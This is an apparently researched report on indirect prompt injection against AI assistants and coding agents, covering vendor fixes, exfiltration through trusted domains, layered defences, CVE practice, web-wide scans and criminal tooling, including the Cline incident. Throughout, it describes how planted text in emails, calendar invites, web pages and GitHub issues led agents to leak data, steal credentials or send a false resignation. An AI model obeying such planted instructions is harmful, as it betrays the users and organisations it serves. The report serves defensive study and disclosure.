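In June 2026, Adversa AI, a company that sells security testing for AI agents, reported a flaw in the chatbot Grok to its developer, xAI. Adversa AI published *Grok chat history leak* (2026) on 20 August, leaving out the working attack text. It could still reproduce the attack on 19 August and described the flaw as unfixed, so the flaw may still be open.

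### What the repairs closed

The vendor's changes are not publicly known for seven of the 18 cases in the table. In nine of the other 11, the vendor closed or narrowed an exfiltration channel. Only the two Gemini repairs of 2025 relied on better recognition of planted instructions, and one also added confirmation steps.

Other vendors made the same choice. Willison noted in January 2024 that Amazon had fixed a leak in Amazon Q for Business, its assistant for companies, by preventing it from producing any links. In July 2026 he described an attack in which a hostile site led Claude to open a series of links in an order that spelled out the user's details. Anthropic stopped Claude from following links in pages it had fetched.

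Willison considers the route for getting data out generally the easiest of his three conditions to remove. A developer can block outside images with ordinary code and check that the block works, but nobody can do the same for a model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text. These repairs prevented real thefts, but they leave the attacker in control of what the assistant writes, and sometimes of what it does. An attacker could still make it give false answers, as in the tests on Bing Chat, or could look for another way to get data out. Radware reported finding one eight days after it published ShadowLeak.

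### Three trusted domains that relayed data

Three of the chains sent data to the attacker through a vendor-owned domain. In each, a content security policy blocked the browser from contacting the attacker's server but allowed it to contact a vendor service that could pass the data on.

To attack Bard, the attacker had to set up a program in Google's Apps Script, so Google could in principle have traced the account. Apps Script is meant to run other people's programs, so Google could not simply have stopped it from doing so. EchoLeak and SearchLeak needed no such account, because the Teams and Bing services fetched whatever address they received. Microsoft could have made those services refuse unfamiliar addresses, at least when the request came from a Copilot answer.

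None of the three fixes is known to have removed the relay. Google left Bard's policy unchanged and probably filtered the image addresses instead. Microsoft did not describe its fix for EchoLeak. It is unclear which of SearchLeak's three weaknesses Microsoft fixed. A few months later, one of the ReLeak chains went through Bing again.

The error is easy to make because this kind of policy trusts addresses based on who owns them, while its security depends on what each address can do. OpenAI had the same problem with a Microsoft domain that ChatGPT's image check trusted. Any customer can rent storage on that domain and read the access logs for it, and Rehberger used those logs to collect the stolen data.

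A vendor can avoid the problem by checking the whole address, as OpenAI does with the crawler-based rule it described in January 2026. An address containing a line from someone's email would fail that check even if it began with a trusted site's name. Microsoft's account of its defences, published a month after EchoLeak, describes image leaks only as requests to the attacker's own server.

### Defences against the whole class

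Vendors have also tried to protect their products against attacks that nobody has reported yet. Two days after EchoLeak became public, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five layers of protection in the Gemini app and in Workspace, Google's office suite:

- Injection classifiers discard hostile content from emails and files.
- Reminders placed around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
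- Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers unsafe.
- The user has to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- A notice tells the user when a defence has stopped an attack.

Within two days of EchoLeak's publication, Google had compared Gemini with its rival's product and written that the image rule made EchoLeak's leak "not applicable to Gemini". This was the kind of response Aim Labs had hoped for. But the statement covered only image leaks in Gemini itself. Google did not finish closing the leak through Gemini's browsing tool until 18 June, five days later, and Noma reported an image leak in Gemini Enterprise, a separate product, that same month.

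Google's post also thanks Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, whose calendar study had not yet been published. Their private report had evidently reached the people building the defences.

By April 2026 Google had made this work routine. Gavish describes a catalogue of attacks that come from Google's own testers, automated testing, outside researchers who report for a reward, and public disclosures. Google assigns each attack to a team, has a model generate variants of it, and uses the variants to retrain the classifiers and Gemini itself. In urgent cases Google can change a central set of rules, for instance to block a particular pattern of text, which is faster than retraining a model.

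That difference in speed helps explain why related attacks return. A rule that blocks one pattern does not stop a reworded attack, and defending against the new wording depends on retraining, which is slower. Gavish writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

In its guidance for developers, Microsoft also advises "assuming indirect prompt injection is inevitable" and designing systems to contain it. In July 2025 it explained how it tries to do this in its own products. One technique, Spotlighting, marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The application puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between all the words, or encodes the whole passage, and tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. A classifier called Prompt Shields looks for known kinds of attack in several languages.

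Microsoft describes both techniques as probabilistic and does not rely on them alone. Companies can use sensitivity labels to keep certain files away from Copilot, and Microsoft blocks known exfiltration channels. It compares this with the protections that stop memory errors in ordinary software from becoming usable attacks. Its researchers have also built FIDES, a system that tracks where information came from and restricts what untrusted text can influence. FIDES is meant to provide a deterministic defence, but Microsoft lists it as research, not as part of Copilot.

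Microsoft also says that when it receives a report, it repairs the flaw and looks for variants of it. The record only partly supports this. After blocking images, Microsoft went on to block some untrusted links. But Rehberger found the Bing Chat leak again in Azure AI Playground within six weeks of the first repair, and after EchoLeak, Microsoft either missed the relay in Bing or left it open.

In July 2026 Microsoft added a defence earlier in the chain. Its email security service now looks for planted instructions aimed at AI assistants and quarantines the messages it rates most likely to contain them. According to Microsoft (2026), the feature is on by default, but only for customers on the more expensive plans.

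OpenAI has put more weight on finding attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained against the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacker can try out an injection in a simulation, read the agent's private reasoning and improve the attempt before settling on a final version. It found a new class of attacks that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened its safeguards without any outside report or publication being involved.

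OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. The company hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

### How the defences hold up

Vendors publish few figures on how well these defences work. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, and Google runs simulated attacks on Workspace with and without each new defence. Google reports that attacks on Gemini succeed less often than before, but doesn't give the current success rate. Microsoft has released more than 370,000 prompts from a contest in which over 800 people tried to get past its defences, though its own summary gives no success rate.

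OpenAI's attacker got the Atlas agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one test the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says it has since used this attack to harden Atlas, but it doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before or after. Its attacker could also read the agent's full reasoning, an advantage that outsiders lack.

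The best public figures are for models alone, without the filters and rules of a finished product. In the 2026 contest run by He and Zharmagambetov, at least some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. On the benchmark Schneier cited that July, the attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with fifteen. If the attempts were independent, each with a 0.2% chance of success, at least one in fifteen would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The lower observed rate suggests that attacks on some tasks failed however often they were tried. If the 2.0% rate held in a real product with no other safeguard, an attacker who sent fifteen emails to each of 1,000 people could still expect to succeed against about 20 of them.

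Researchers who attacked finished products could improve on such odds by studying a defence and adapting to it, as Yair did with Google's new protections and Cato did with Microsoft's. These results show that a skilled team with time can get past such defences. They are weak evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

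## Whether publication warned the organisations that use these assistants

When a vendor fixes an assistant on its own servers, the organisations that use it have nothing to install. A warning can still help them decide whether to limit what the assistant reads, switch off a feature, or search old records for signs of an attack. How much it helps depends on when it arrives and how detailed it is.

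### What a deployer could do with each disclosure

| Case | State of the flaw at publication | What a deployer could still do | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT image leak, 2023 | Open | Keep confidential material out of chats that read outside text | None known |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Open for about a day at most | Switch Slack AI off, search public channels for planted messages | None known |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Fixed the month before | Search mailboxes for similar emails, keep outside email away from Copilot | CVE-2025-32711 |
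| SearchLeak, 2026 | Fixed | Limit which data Copilot can search | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Three coding agents, 2026 | Partly mitigated | Update, remove unneeded tools and secrets, approve outside contributions first | None reported |

Organisations had the longest useful warning about the ChatGPT leak, because OpenAI had declined to fix it. The warning remained useful after the partial fix of December 2023. Rehberger had found that the iPhone app still leaked data, so a company could have told its staff to use the web version.

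Slack's customers had very little time to respond. The file settings PromptArmor wanted them to change would not have stopped the attacks it had demonstrated, so its report was more useful for checking whether similar attacks had already happened. An administrator could search public channels for anything like the published example, whereas Slack's own announcement was too vague to guide such a search.

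Microsoft's customers did not learn of EchoLeak until 11 June 2025, about five months after Aim Labs reported the flaw. Coordinated disclosure always involves a delay like this, which protects customers only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Microsoft then described the flaw in its advisory as "AI command injection in M365 Copilot" and told customers they did not need to do anything, as SecurityWeek reported. Security teams could learn more from Aim's account, which described the kind of email to look for.

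The EchoLeak warning may have been more useful against later attacks. The ReLeak chains, which Cato published in December 2026, also began with an unopened email. A company that had responded to EchoLeak by keeping outside email away from Copilot would probably have been safe from ReLeak too, if the setting worked as described, but one that had only noted that EchoLeak was fixed would not.

### How CVE practice changed for cloud services

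For most of the CVE system's history, cloud providers did not disclose flaws they had repaired themselves. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) attributes this practice to the view that customers with no update to install needed no further information. In June 2024 the company announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act.

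Microsoft cited a new rule from the CVE Program, which runs the system of identifiers for security flaws. Under that rule, a vendor should disclose a flaw and give it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone else needs to act or assess their own risk. Vendors should therefore now disclose a serious flaw even if they have fixed it on their own servers.

Google's cloud division made the same commitment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. For example, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists a flaw in BigQuery (its data analysis service) and two related products, with a CVE and a critical rating. Google tells customers in the entry that it has already dealt with the flaw.

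EchoLeak received its identifier a year after Microsoft's announcement, and under the older custom it might never have had one. Security teams could use the identifier to track the flaw, and two US bodies could record their own assessments under it, the National Vulnerability Database for severity and CISA for exploitation. The ChatGPT image leak came before the change. Slack's flaw came two months after Microsoft's announcement, but customers had only PromptArmor's report, the press coverage and a short statement from Slack.

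The new practice has gaps. Microsoft promises CVEs only for flaws it considers critical, and it had closed Rehberger's first report on ASCII smuggling as low severity. Google's promise covers Google Cloud. SafeBreach lists no CVE for the flaw that let attackers hijack Gemini through phone notifications, although Google treated that report as a high priority.

Customers can also miss the entries that do exist. Microsoft added a column to its security guide that shows whether an entry requires customer action, and a matching tag for automated tools, because some customers would not want to spend time on flaws they cannot patch. A team that filters out entries requiring no action would probably never see EchoLeak. Skipping these entries would make sense for most cloud flaws, but a team that knew about EchoLeak could have reconsidered whether Copilot should read email from strangers.

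#### Who decides whether an injection flaw gets a CVE

Many vendors assign vulnerability identifiers for their own products. If a vendor declines, another authority can assign one, and neither may refuse solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. But the main disclosure rule uses the word "should", which the programme defines as a recommendation.

The latest rules also leave it unclear which prompt injection flaws count as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advises against treating a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An injection classifier is almost by definition an imperfect detector, so an email reworded to get past one might not qualify, while the gap in Copilot's link filter probably would.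 A chain that ends in stolen data should still qualify as a whole, because the rules define a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The CVE programme has been working on clearer advice about when flaws such as prompt injection should receive CVEs, and minutes of its governing board describe a draft playbook from an AI working group. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications built on models, and less often in the models themselves. This fits the chains against Copilot and Bard, where vendors could fix the application without changing how the model read text. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analysed AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025 and considered it unclear whether the CVE system was ready to capture such flaws adequately.

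### Three bounties and no advisories

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three work on software projects stored on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes and report bugs. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how text in those proposals and reports could make the agents reveal a project's passwords and access keys. The attacker could retrieve the stolen data through GitHub, without needing a server. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's tool first, then tested the other two with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

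Guan reported the first flaw in October 2025. Anthropic rated it 9.4 out of 10, paid him $100 in November, blocked one of the agent's tools and added a warning to its documentation. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After he sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March, calling the problem a known limitation of the design.

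The repairs were limited. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had added cautionary instructions to Gemini's prompt but left its tools unchanged. He thought the method would still work in principle against Anthropic's agent, though he had not tried to fully bypass the fix.

The claim that none of the companies issued a CVE or a public advisory comes from *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), a Register article based on an interview with Guan. Guan's own write-up covers the bounties and the companies' replies but does not discuss missing CVEs. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* repeats the claim but adds little independent support, and it calls Google's payment undisclosed although Guan had published the amount. The claim is still probably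 right, because the companies could easily have refuted it by pointing to a public CVE record or advisory, but none of them answered Lyons's questions.

These omissions mattered more than a missing CVE for a cloud assistant would have, because customers had to update the tool themselves. Projects can stay on an old version, and Guan told Lyons he knew for certain that some users were on a vulnerable one, though he gave no number. The Next Web points out that, without a CVE, automated scanners would not flag the old version. Anthropic's tool apparently got no CVE even though its flaw scored slightly higher than the 9.3 Microsoft gave EchoLeak, which got one although its customers had nothing to install.

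Anthropic revised the documentation to warn that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted contributions. It also recommends a setting that requires a maintainer to approve outside contributions before the agent runs. This advice is practical, but a team that had installed the tool months earlier would have had little reason to read the documentation again.

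The company could argue that a documented limitation is not a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules that took effect in August 2026, an authority can decide this about a default setting if its risks are widely known and consistently documented. But authorities should generally agree when a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, and Anthropic had given this one a critical score. The Next Web suggests another explanation, that the industry has no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. However, EchoLeak shows that the existing system can handle them, and the same article mentions three CVEs for another Anthropic tool that connects AI models to code repositories.

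Guan's publication gave organisations some of the information they lacked. He explained who was exposed, noting that GitHub by default withholds secrets when a proposed change comes from an outside copy of a project, but that some projects override this. He also told teams to look for hidden text in issues they had already assigned to Copilot. He recommended giving each agent only the tools and secrets its job requires, because blocking known bad commands one at a time leaves others available.

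### How the cases entered official guidance

Guidance from public bodies reaches organisations that do not follow security researchers' blogs. According to Endres, the work of Greshake and colleagues had already shaped the BSI's July 2023 warning and OWASP's decision to rank prompt injection as the top risk for language model applications.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cites that ranking in a December 2025 article. In it, David C thanks Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind many of the published chains, for discussions, so Rehberger had some influence on the article. But the article does not name EchoLeak or any other chain. Its example is a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV to get an interview. A company that uses Copilot would learn from the article that the risk is real and lasting, but not that someone had already used an email to get company data out of Copilot.

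It does advise security teams to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after every product and filter is in place, and warns that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because a stranger who emails a company has no right to search its files. It would also make an assistant less useful, since employees often want it to compare an outside email with internal documents.

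The article recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. According to the article, attackers are likely to need several attempts, so failed requests could reveal an attack early. This would work less well against the chains that researchers developed on their own accounts, because an attacker who practised the same way would leave no failed attempts in the victim's logs. Customers of a cloud assistant also depend on what the vendor records, and the records of both Copilot and Slack AI had gaps.

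The centre has no product to sell, so its advice is a useful check on the security companies that published many of the chains. It warns buyers to beware of suppliers that claim their products "stop" prompt injection and to prefer those that explain how they reduce the risk. Aim Labs makes the kind of claim the centre warns about when it says it can stop attacks like EchoLeak.

### Whether deployers acted

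There is little evidence that organisations using these assistants changed anything because of these cases. The British government is one of the few on record as having considered the risk. Willison, in *prompt injection*, quotes a minister, Lord Vallance, answering a parliamentary question tabled on 14 October 2024. Vallance wrote that the government had assessed the risk of prompt injection, "including from material provided outside of government", as part of its framework for using generative AI.

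That shows official awareness of indirect prompt injection. It is weak evidence that a publication caused this awareness, because the answer names no case and the framework dates from January 2024, before the Slack AI and EchoLeak disclosures. The answer also does not mention any department restricting or switching off an assistant.

Vendors have given organisations more controls, such as Slack's channel restrictions and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. They may have done so because worried customers wanted them, but the existence of these controls does not show that anyone uses them. Adir Gruss of Aim Security says large companies are terrified of AI agents, but even if he is right, they may not have changed any settings.

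## Whether attacks followed publication

No one is known to have used the published chains against Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Gemini, Slack AI or Copilot in a real attack. Microsoft, for example, said that EchoLeak had not affected any customers. But people plant instructions for AI assistants on live websites and in phishing emails, and at least one measurement shows malicious cases increasing. Two large studies of the public web indicate how common such text is and what it is meant to do.

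### What scans of the public web found

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. The researchers first looked for phrases common in injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers then used Gemini to classify each passage by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on its page. People checked the results.

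Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had planted jokes that changed an assistant's tone, and others told assistants what to include in a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. One site tried to deter AI agents by luring them to a page that never finished loading.

A small number of pages tried to steal data, and others tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and that most of the people behind them were running experiments or playing pranks. It did not find significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. This is the most direct evidence available on whether attackers copy publications, although "significant" does not rule out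 a few copies.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), but three months is a short period. Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. Google also does not say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size.

The scan could not have found copies of most of the best-known chains, because those began with emails, calendar invitations, shared documents or workplace messages, which Common Crawl does not collect. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google plans to study social media separately.

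The search phrases could also have missed some attacks. The EchoLeak email never mentioned AI and read like a note to a colleague, so a web page written the same way would probably have contained none of the phrases.

#### Who plants the text, and why

Google described types of injection but did not count them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang did so in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases, and added results from Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers. Of 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 as injections. Those in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

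Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 1.4% were in comments and other user posts, which Greshake had suggested in 2023 as a way for an attacker to use someone else's site.

The authors' purposes were mostly unrelated to theft:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
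| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job applicant | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted only the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. The other four sought other secrets.

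Many authors evidently reused the same wording, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Most of this text was also too old to have been copied from the 2025 attacks. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier versions of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages saved a year earlier, in October 2024, about two thirds already contained an injection, before researchers had reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. The figure cannot show whether injections became more common over that year, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had since removed the injections.

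#### How often the planted text worked

The researchers also tested whether such text affects models by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 injections, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text.

Plain text lacks the code that shows a passage was hidden from human readers. Models given the code followed injections less often, partly because the longer input made some of them fail before they could answer. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

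These rates are a poor guide to the published chains, because researchers developed those by studying one product and rewriting their text until it worked. The trials also covered only summaries, not assistants that can open files or send messages. The count of 15,387 is a minimum for the pages searched, since the method could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. A site could also show hostile text only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a harmless page.

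### Attacks reported by security companies

Security companies can see emails and web traffic that a public archive does not contain. All the companies whose findings follow also sell protection against these attacks, so they benefit if the threat looks serious.

On 30 July 2025, seven weeks after EchoLeak became public, the email security company Barracuda reported in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) that its analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. The timing would fit attackers copying EchoLeak, but the report illustrated its claim with a research example, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, rather than a criminal's email.

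#### A scam advertisement and other web pages

In December 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text meant to get it approved by AI systems that review advertisements. According to Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, the page contained 24 injection attempts, some labelled by technique in the page's code. The labels suggest that whoever wrote the page may have worked from a list of known methods, though Unit 42 does not trace where the labels came from.

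Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection, but that it knows of no confirmed case in which injected text fooled an advertisement checker in actual use. The page containing the injection was a real scam, so shoppers may have lost money, but there is no evidence that the injection contributed to any losses.

Unit 42 also found pages that tried to make an assistant send $5,000 to the attacker, buy a subscription or delete a database. It rated the severity of each by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which techniques worked. It therefore rated a short hidden instruction to delete a database as critical, even if no assistant ever obeyed it.

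The security company Forcepoint described ten more injections on live sites on 22 April 2026, a day before Google's study came out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists financial fraud, data destruction and API key theft among their aims. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani warns that attackers can now target agents that process payments. He told the magazine that an assistant that can only summarise pages poses little risk, and that the risk grows as an assistant is allowed to do more. Finding payment instructions on a page does not show that an assistant made a payment.

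Forcepoint's search also flagged stock phrases, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Such searches mostly find crude attacks, which partly explains why the known cases are unsophisticated. The companies' totals can't simply be added together, because the same page may appear in more than one report.

#### A repeated payment scam

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* provides stronger evidence of criminal intent. The security company found two campaigns. In one, a site posing as documentation for a programming library targeted AI coding assistants with a payment scam. In the other, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make AI models treat it as genuine. Paganini (2026) covered both campaigns on 6 July in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*.

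Both campaigns manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Zscaler linked the person behind the payment scam to ten GitHub repositories connected to similar sites. SC Media reported that these sites requested small payments from agents, supposedly to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

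There were ten repositories, so this was probably not a prank or a single experiment. They show that someone kept trying, but not that any assistant sent money. SC Media describes the DeBank impersonation as unsuccessful.

#### Tools for sale

In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint reported that people on closed criminal forums were selling tools for indirect prompt injection, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* lists tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions.

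The calendar tool presents its instructions as a meeting agenda, which reaches an assistant much as the calendar attacks on Gemini did. In the example Proofpoint saw, the agenda contained instructions for the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

Proofpoint considers the tools experimental and reports no victims. It doubts that an assistant would read the hidden text in one of the PDF files, because of where the seller had put it. An advertisement shows that a seller expects demand, but not that the tool works or that anyone has used it successfully.

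Proofpoint openly acknowledges the lack of real attacks. Yaniv Miron, a researcher there, says in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) that research and speculation have driven most reporting on the subject. The company suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works well.

#### Phishing emails with two targets

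In October 2026 Barracuda described a phishing email aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The email contained a password-protected attachment and its password, and opening the attachment could lead to stolen logins or malware. Hidden text could also make the assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent in its summary (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

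This attack only requires the assistant to mislead its user into doing what the attacker wants, so it does not need an exfiltration channel. The usual fixes after a published chain, such as blocking external images or checking web addresses, would therefore not stop it. Greshake and colleagues had shown the same basic idea on Bing Chat in 2023.

Barracuda's examples also include an invoice email whose hidden text told an assistant to add a false instruction to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and Mascellino reports no loss from it.

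In July Barracuda had counted more than a million phishing attacks that used "text salting", in which the sender hides large amounts of harmless text in an email to confuse filters. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) describes this as an old spam technique that also works against newer AI filters. The hidden text contains no instructions for an assistant, so these attacks are not evidence that prompt injection has become common.

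Some injections may have caused harm that these reports do not cover. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection in May.

### Cline: a flaw used before its publication

The clearest case of someone using a researcher's injection involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that text planted in a report could start an exploit chain that gave an attacker the credentials to publish new versions of Cline.

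The main events were:

- **1 January 2026:** Khan reported the flaw privately. He tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks without getting a useful answer.
- **28 January:** An unknown person attacked Cline's project through the flaw.
- **9 February:** Khan published his findings, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes.
- **17 February:** Someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours.

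In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted January attack from archived GitHub activity and dated it to 12 days before Khan's post. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) leaves out that attack and says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the post, which makes the post look like the cause.

Khan's tests of the flaw very likely led to the attack, although the planned publication did not. He had run them in a copy of Cline's project that was publicly visible from 2 January, before the flaw was repaired, and the attacker's text closely followed the tests. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's public activity.

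The post got the vulnerable agent removed after private reports had achieved nothing in 39 days. It could also have prevented the February release, but when Cline tried to replace its credentials after the post, it deleted the wrong one and left the stolen one working, according to its *Postmortem* (2026). Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that an anonymous source told him on 10 February that the stolen credentials still worked. He passed this on, and Cline assured him the next day that it had revoked them all.

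The post may still have affected the timing of the release. Khan had seen signs of an intrusion into Cline's release system between 31 January and 3 February, so the attacker may have had the credential for about two weeks before using it, and nobody has explained the delay.

The damage was limited. The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, but otherwise matched the previous release. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads and quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the overall impact low. Cline found no evidence that the incident exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database.

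Whether this was an attack in the wild depends on who did it. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards, because the same account had tested a repository where another company invited such attempts. If so, the release was probably a demonstration. But Cline had not invited the test, and the people who downloaded the release had not agreed to take part.

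The case also differs from the published attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini because the victim was a software company that had given an agent too much access, and the attacker took the company's credentials instead of a user's emails or files. It shows that someone will copy a working injection before the flaw is fixed, but not how often this happens to office assistants.

### What could explain a rise in attacks

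If attackers learn from publications, their attacks should resemble published ones, and the Cline attack clearly did. The criminal tools that Proofpoint found are a weaker example. Researchers had suggested hiding instructions in text the same colour as the background, and Proofpoint then saw sellers testing this. The sellers could also have read about the calendar technique, which Proofpoint calls novel, because Nassi and colleagues had published calendar attacks on Gemini almost a year earlier.

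Attackers could also have thought of using calendar invitations themselves, since criminals were already sending phishing links in them. The same is true of hiding text on web pages, which spammers did long before AI assistants existed. Most of the web injections found by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues bear little resemblance to the published data thefts.

This may be partly because vendors had usually fixed a flaw before publication, so copying the chain exactly would have achieved nothing. An attacker could still reuse the general idea, but would need to find another way past the defences, which takes more skill than sending the published text.

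ChatGPT's image leak is a better test, because the method was public for about eight months before OpenAI partly fixed it. No known attack used it. However, far fewer people had connected ChatGPT to their email and files in 2023 than did later, so there was less to steal.

People can also discover the same weakness independently. Samoilenko and Rehberger found the ChatGPT leak within days of each other. In the Cline case, the security company Aikido had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, and the other tools an attacker needed were available too. Someone might well have attacked Cline even if Khan had kept his tests private.

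As assistants become more capable, attackers have another reason to target them. Putting instructions to pay a fee on a web page is pointless unless some agents can make payments, which may be why payment scams figure so prominently in the 2026 reports. Google expects attacks to grow, arguing that older assistants carried out malicious instructions too unreliably to be worth attacking, while newer ones can do more and are more valuable targets. Attackers can also use AI agents to lower their costs.

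Each new assistant feature gives researchers something to test and criminals something to exploit, so publications and attacks could increase together even if neither influenced the other. A rise in attacks after a busy year of research is therefore weak evidence that the research caused it.

Some of the apparent rise in threat reports may come from more companies looking for attacks, but Google's 32% increase does not, because Google ran its scan on snapshots from different months. That increase could have come from copying, from better targets or from a few site owners adding the same text to many pages. Google gives no growth figure for jokes and other harmless injections. If those grew just as fast, the cause was more likely a general increase in people writing text for AI agents than published attacks.

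The spread of more capable assistants seems the best explanation for the new payment scams, and only the Cline case has good evidence that an attacker copied a published chain. Email providers and security companies could get better evidence by searching their records for a distinctive feature of one published chain, such as EchoLeak's unusual link format, and comparing emails sent before and after publication. None of the reports described here includes such a comparison.

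### Thefts that leave little trace

All the known cases happened where someone could notice them. The web injections were on public pages, the phishing emails reached a security company's filters, and the Cline release was a public download. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations on the day of the Cline release, according to The Hacker News.

A theft through an office assistant could be much harder to detect. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, for example, gave the victim almost nothing to notice. The calendar text that Proofpoint found was meant to delete itself, which would remove the best evidence of the attack. A company that later learned its data had leaked might blame a stolen password and never examine the assistant.

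The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence against many thefts than against a few. Suppose each theft had a 1% chance of being discovered and made public, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would stay hidden is about 37% for 100 thefts (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 0.004% for 1,000. The 1% is only an illustration, and a single flaw in detection could hide many thefts at once, which would make the lack of known thefts weaker evidence.

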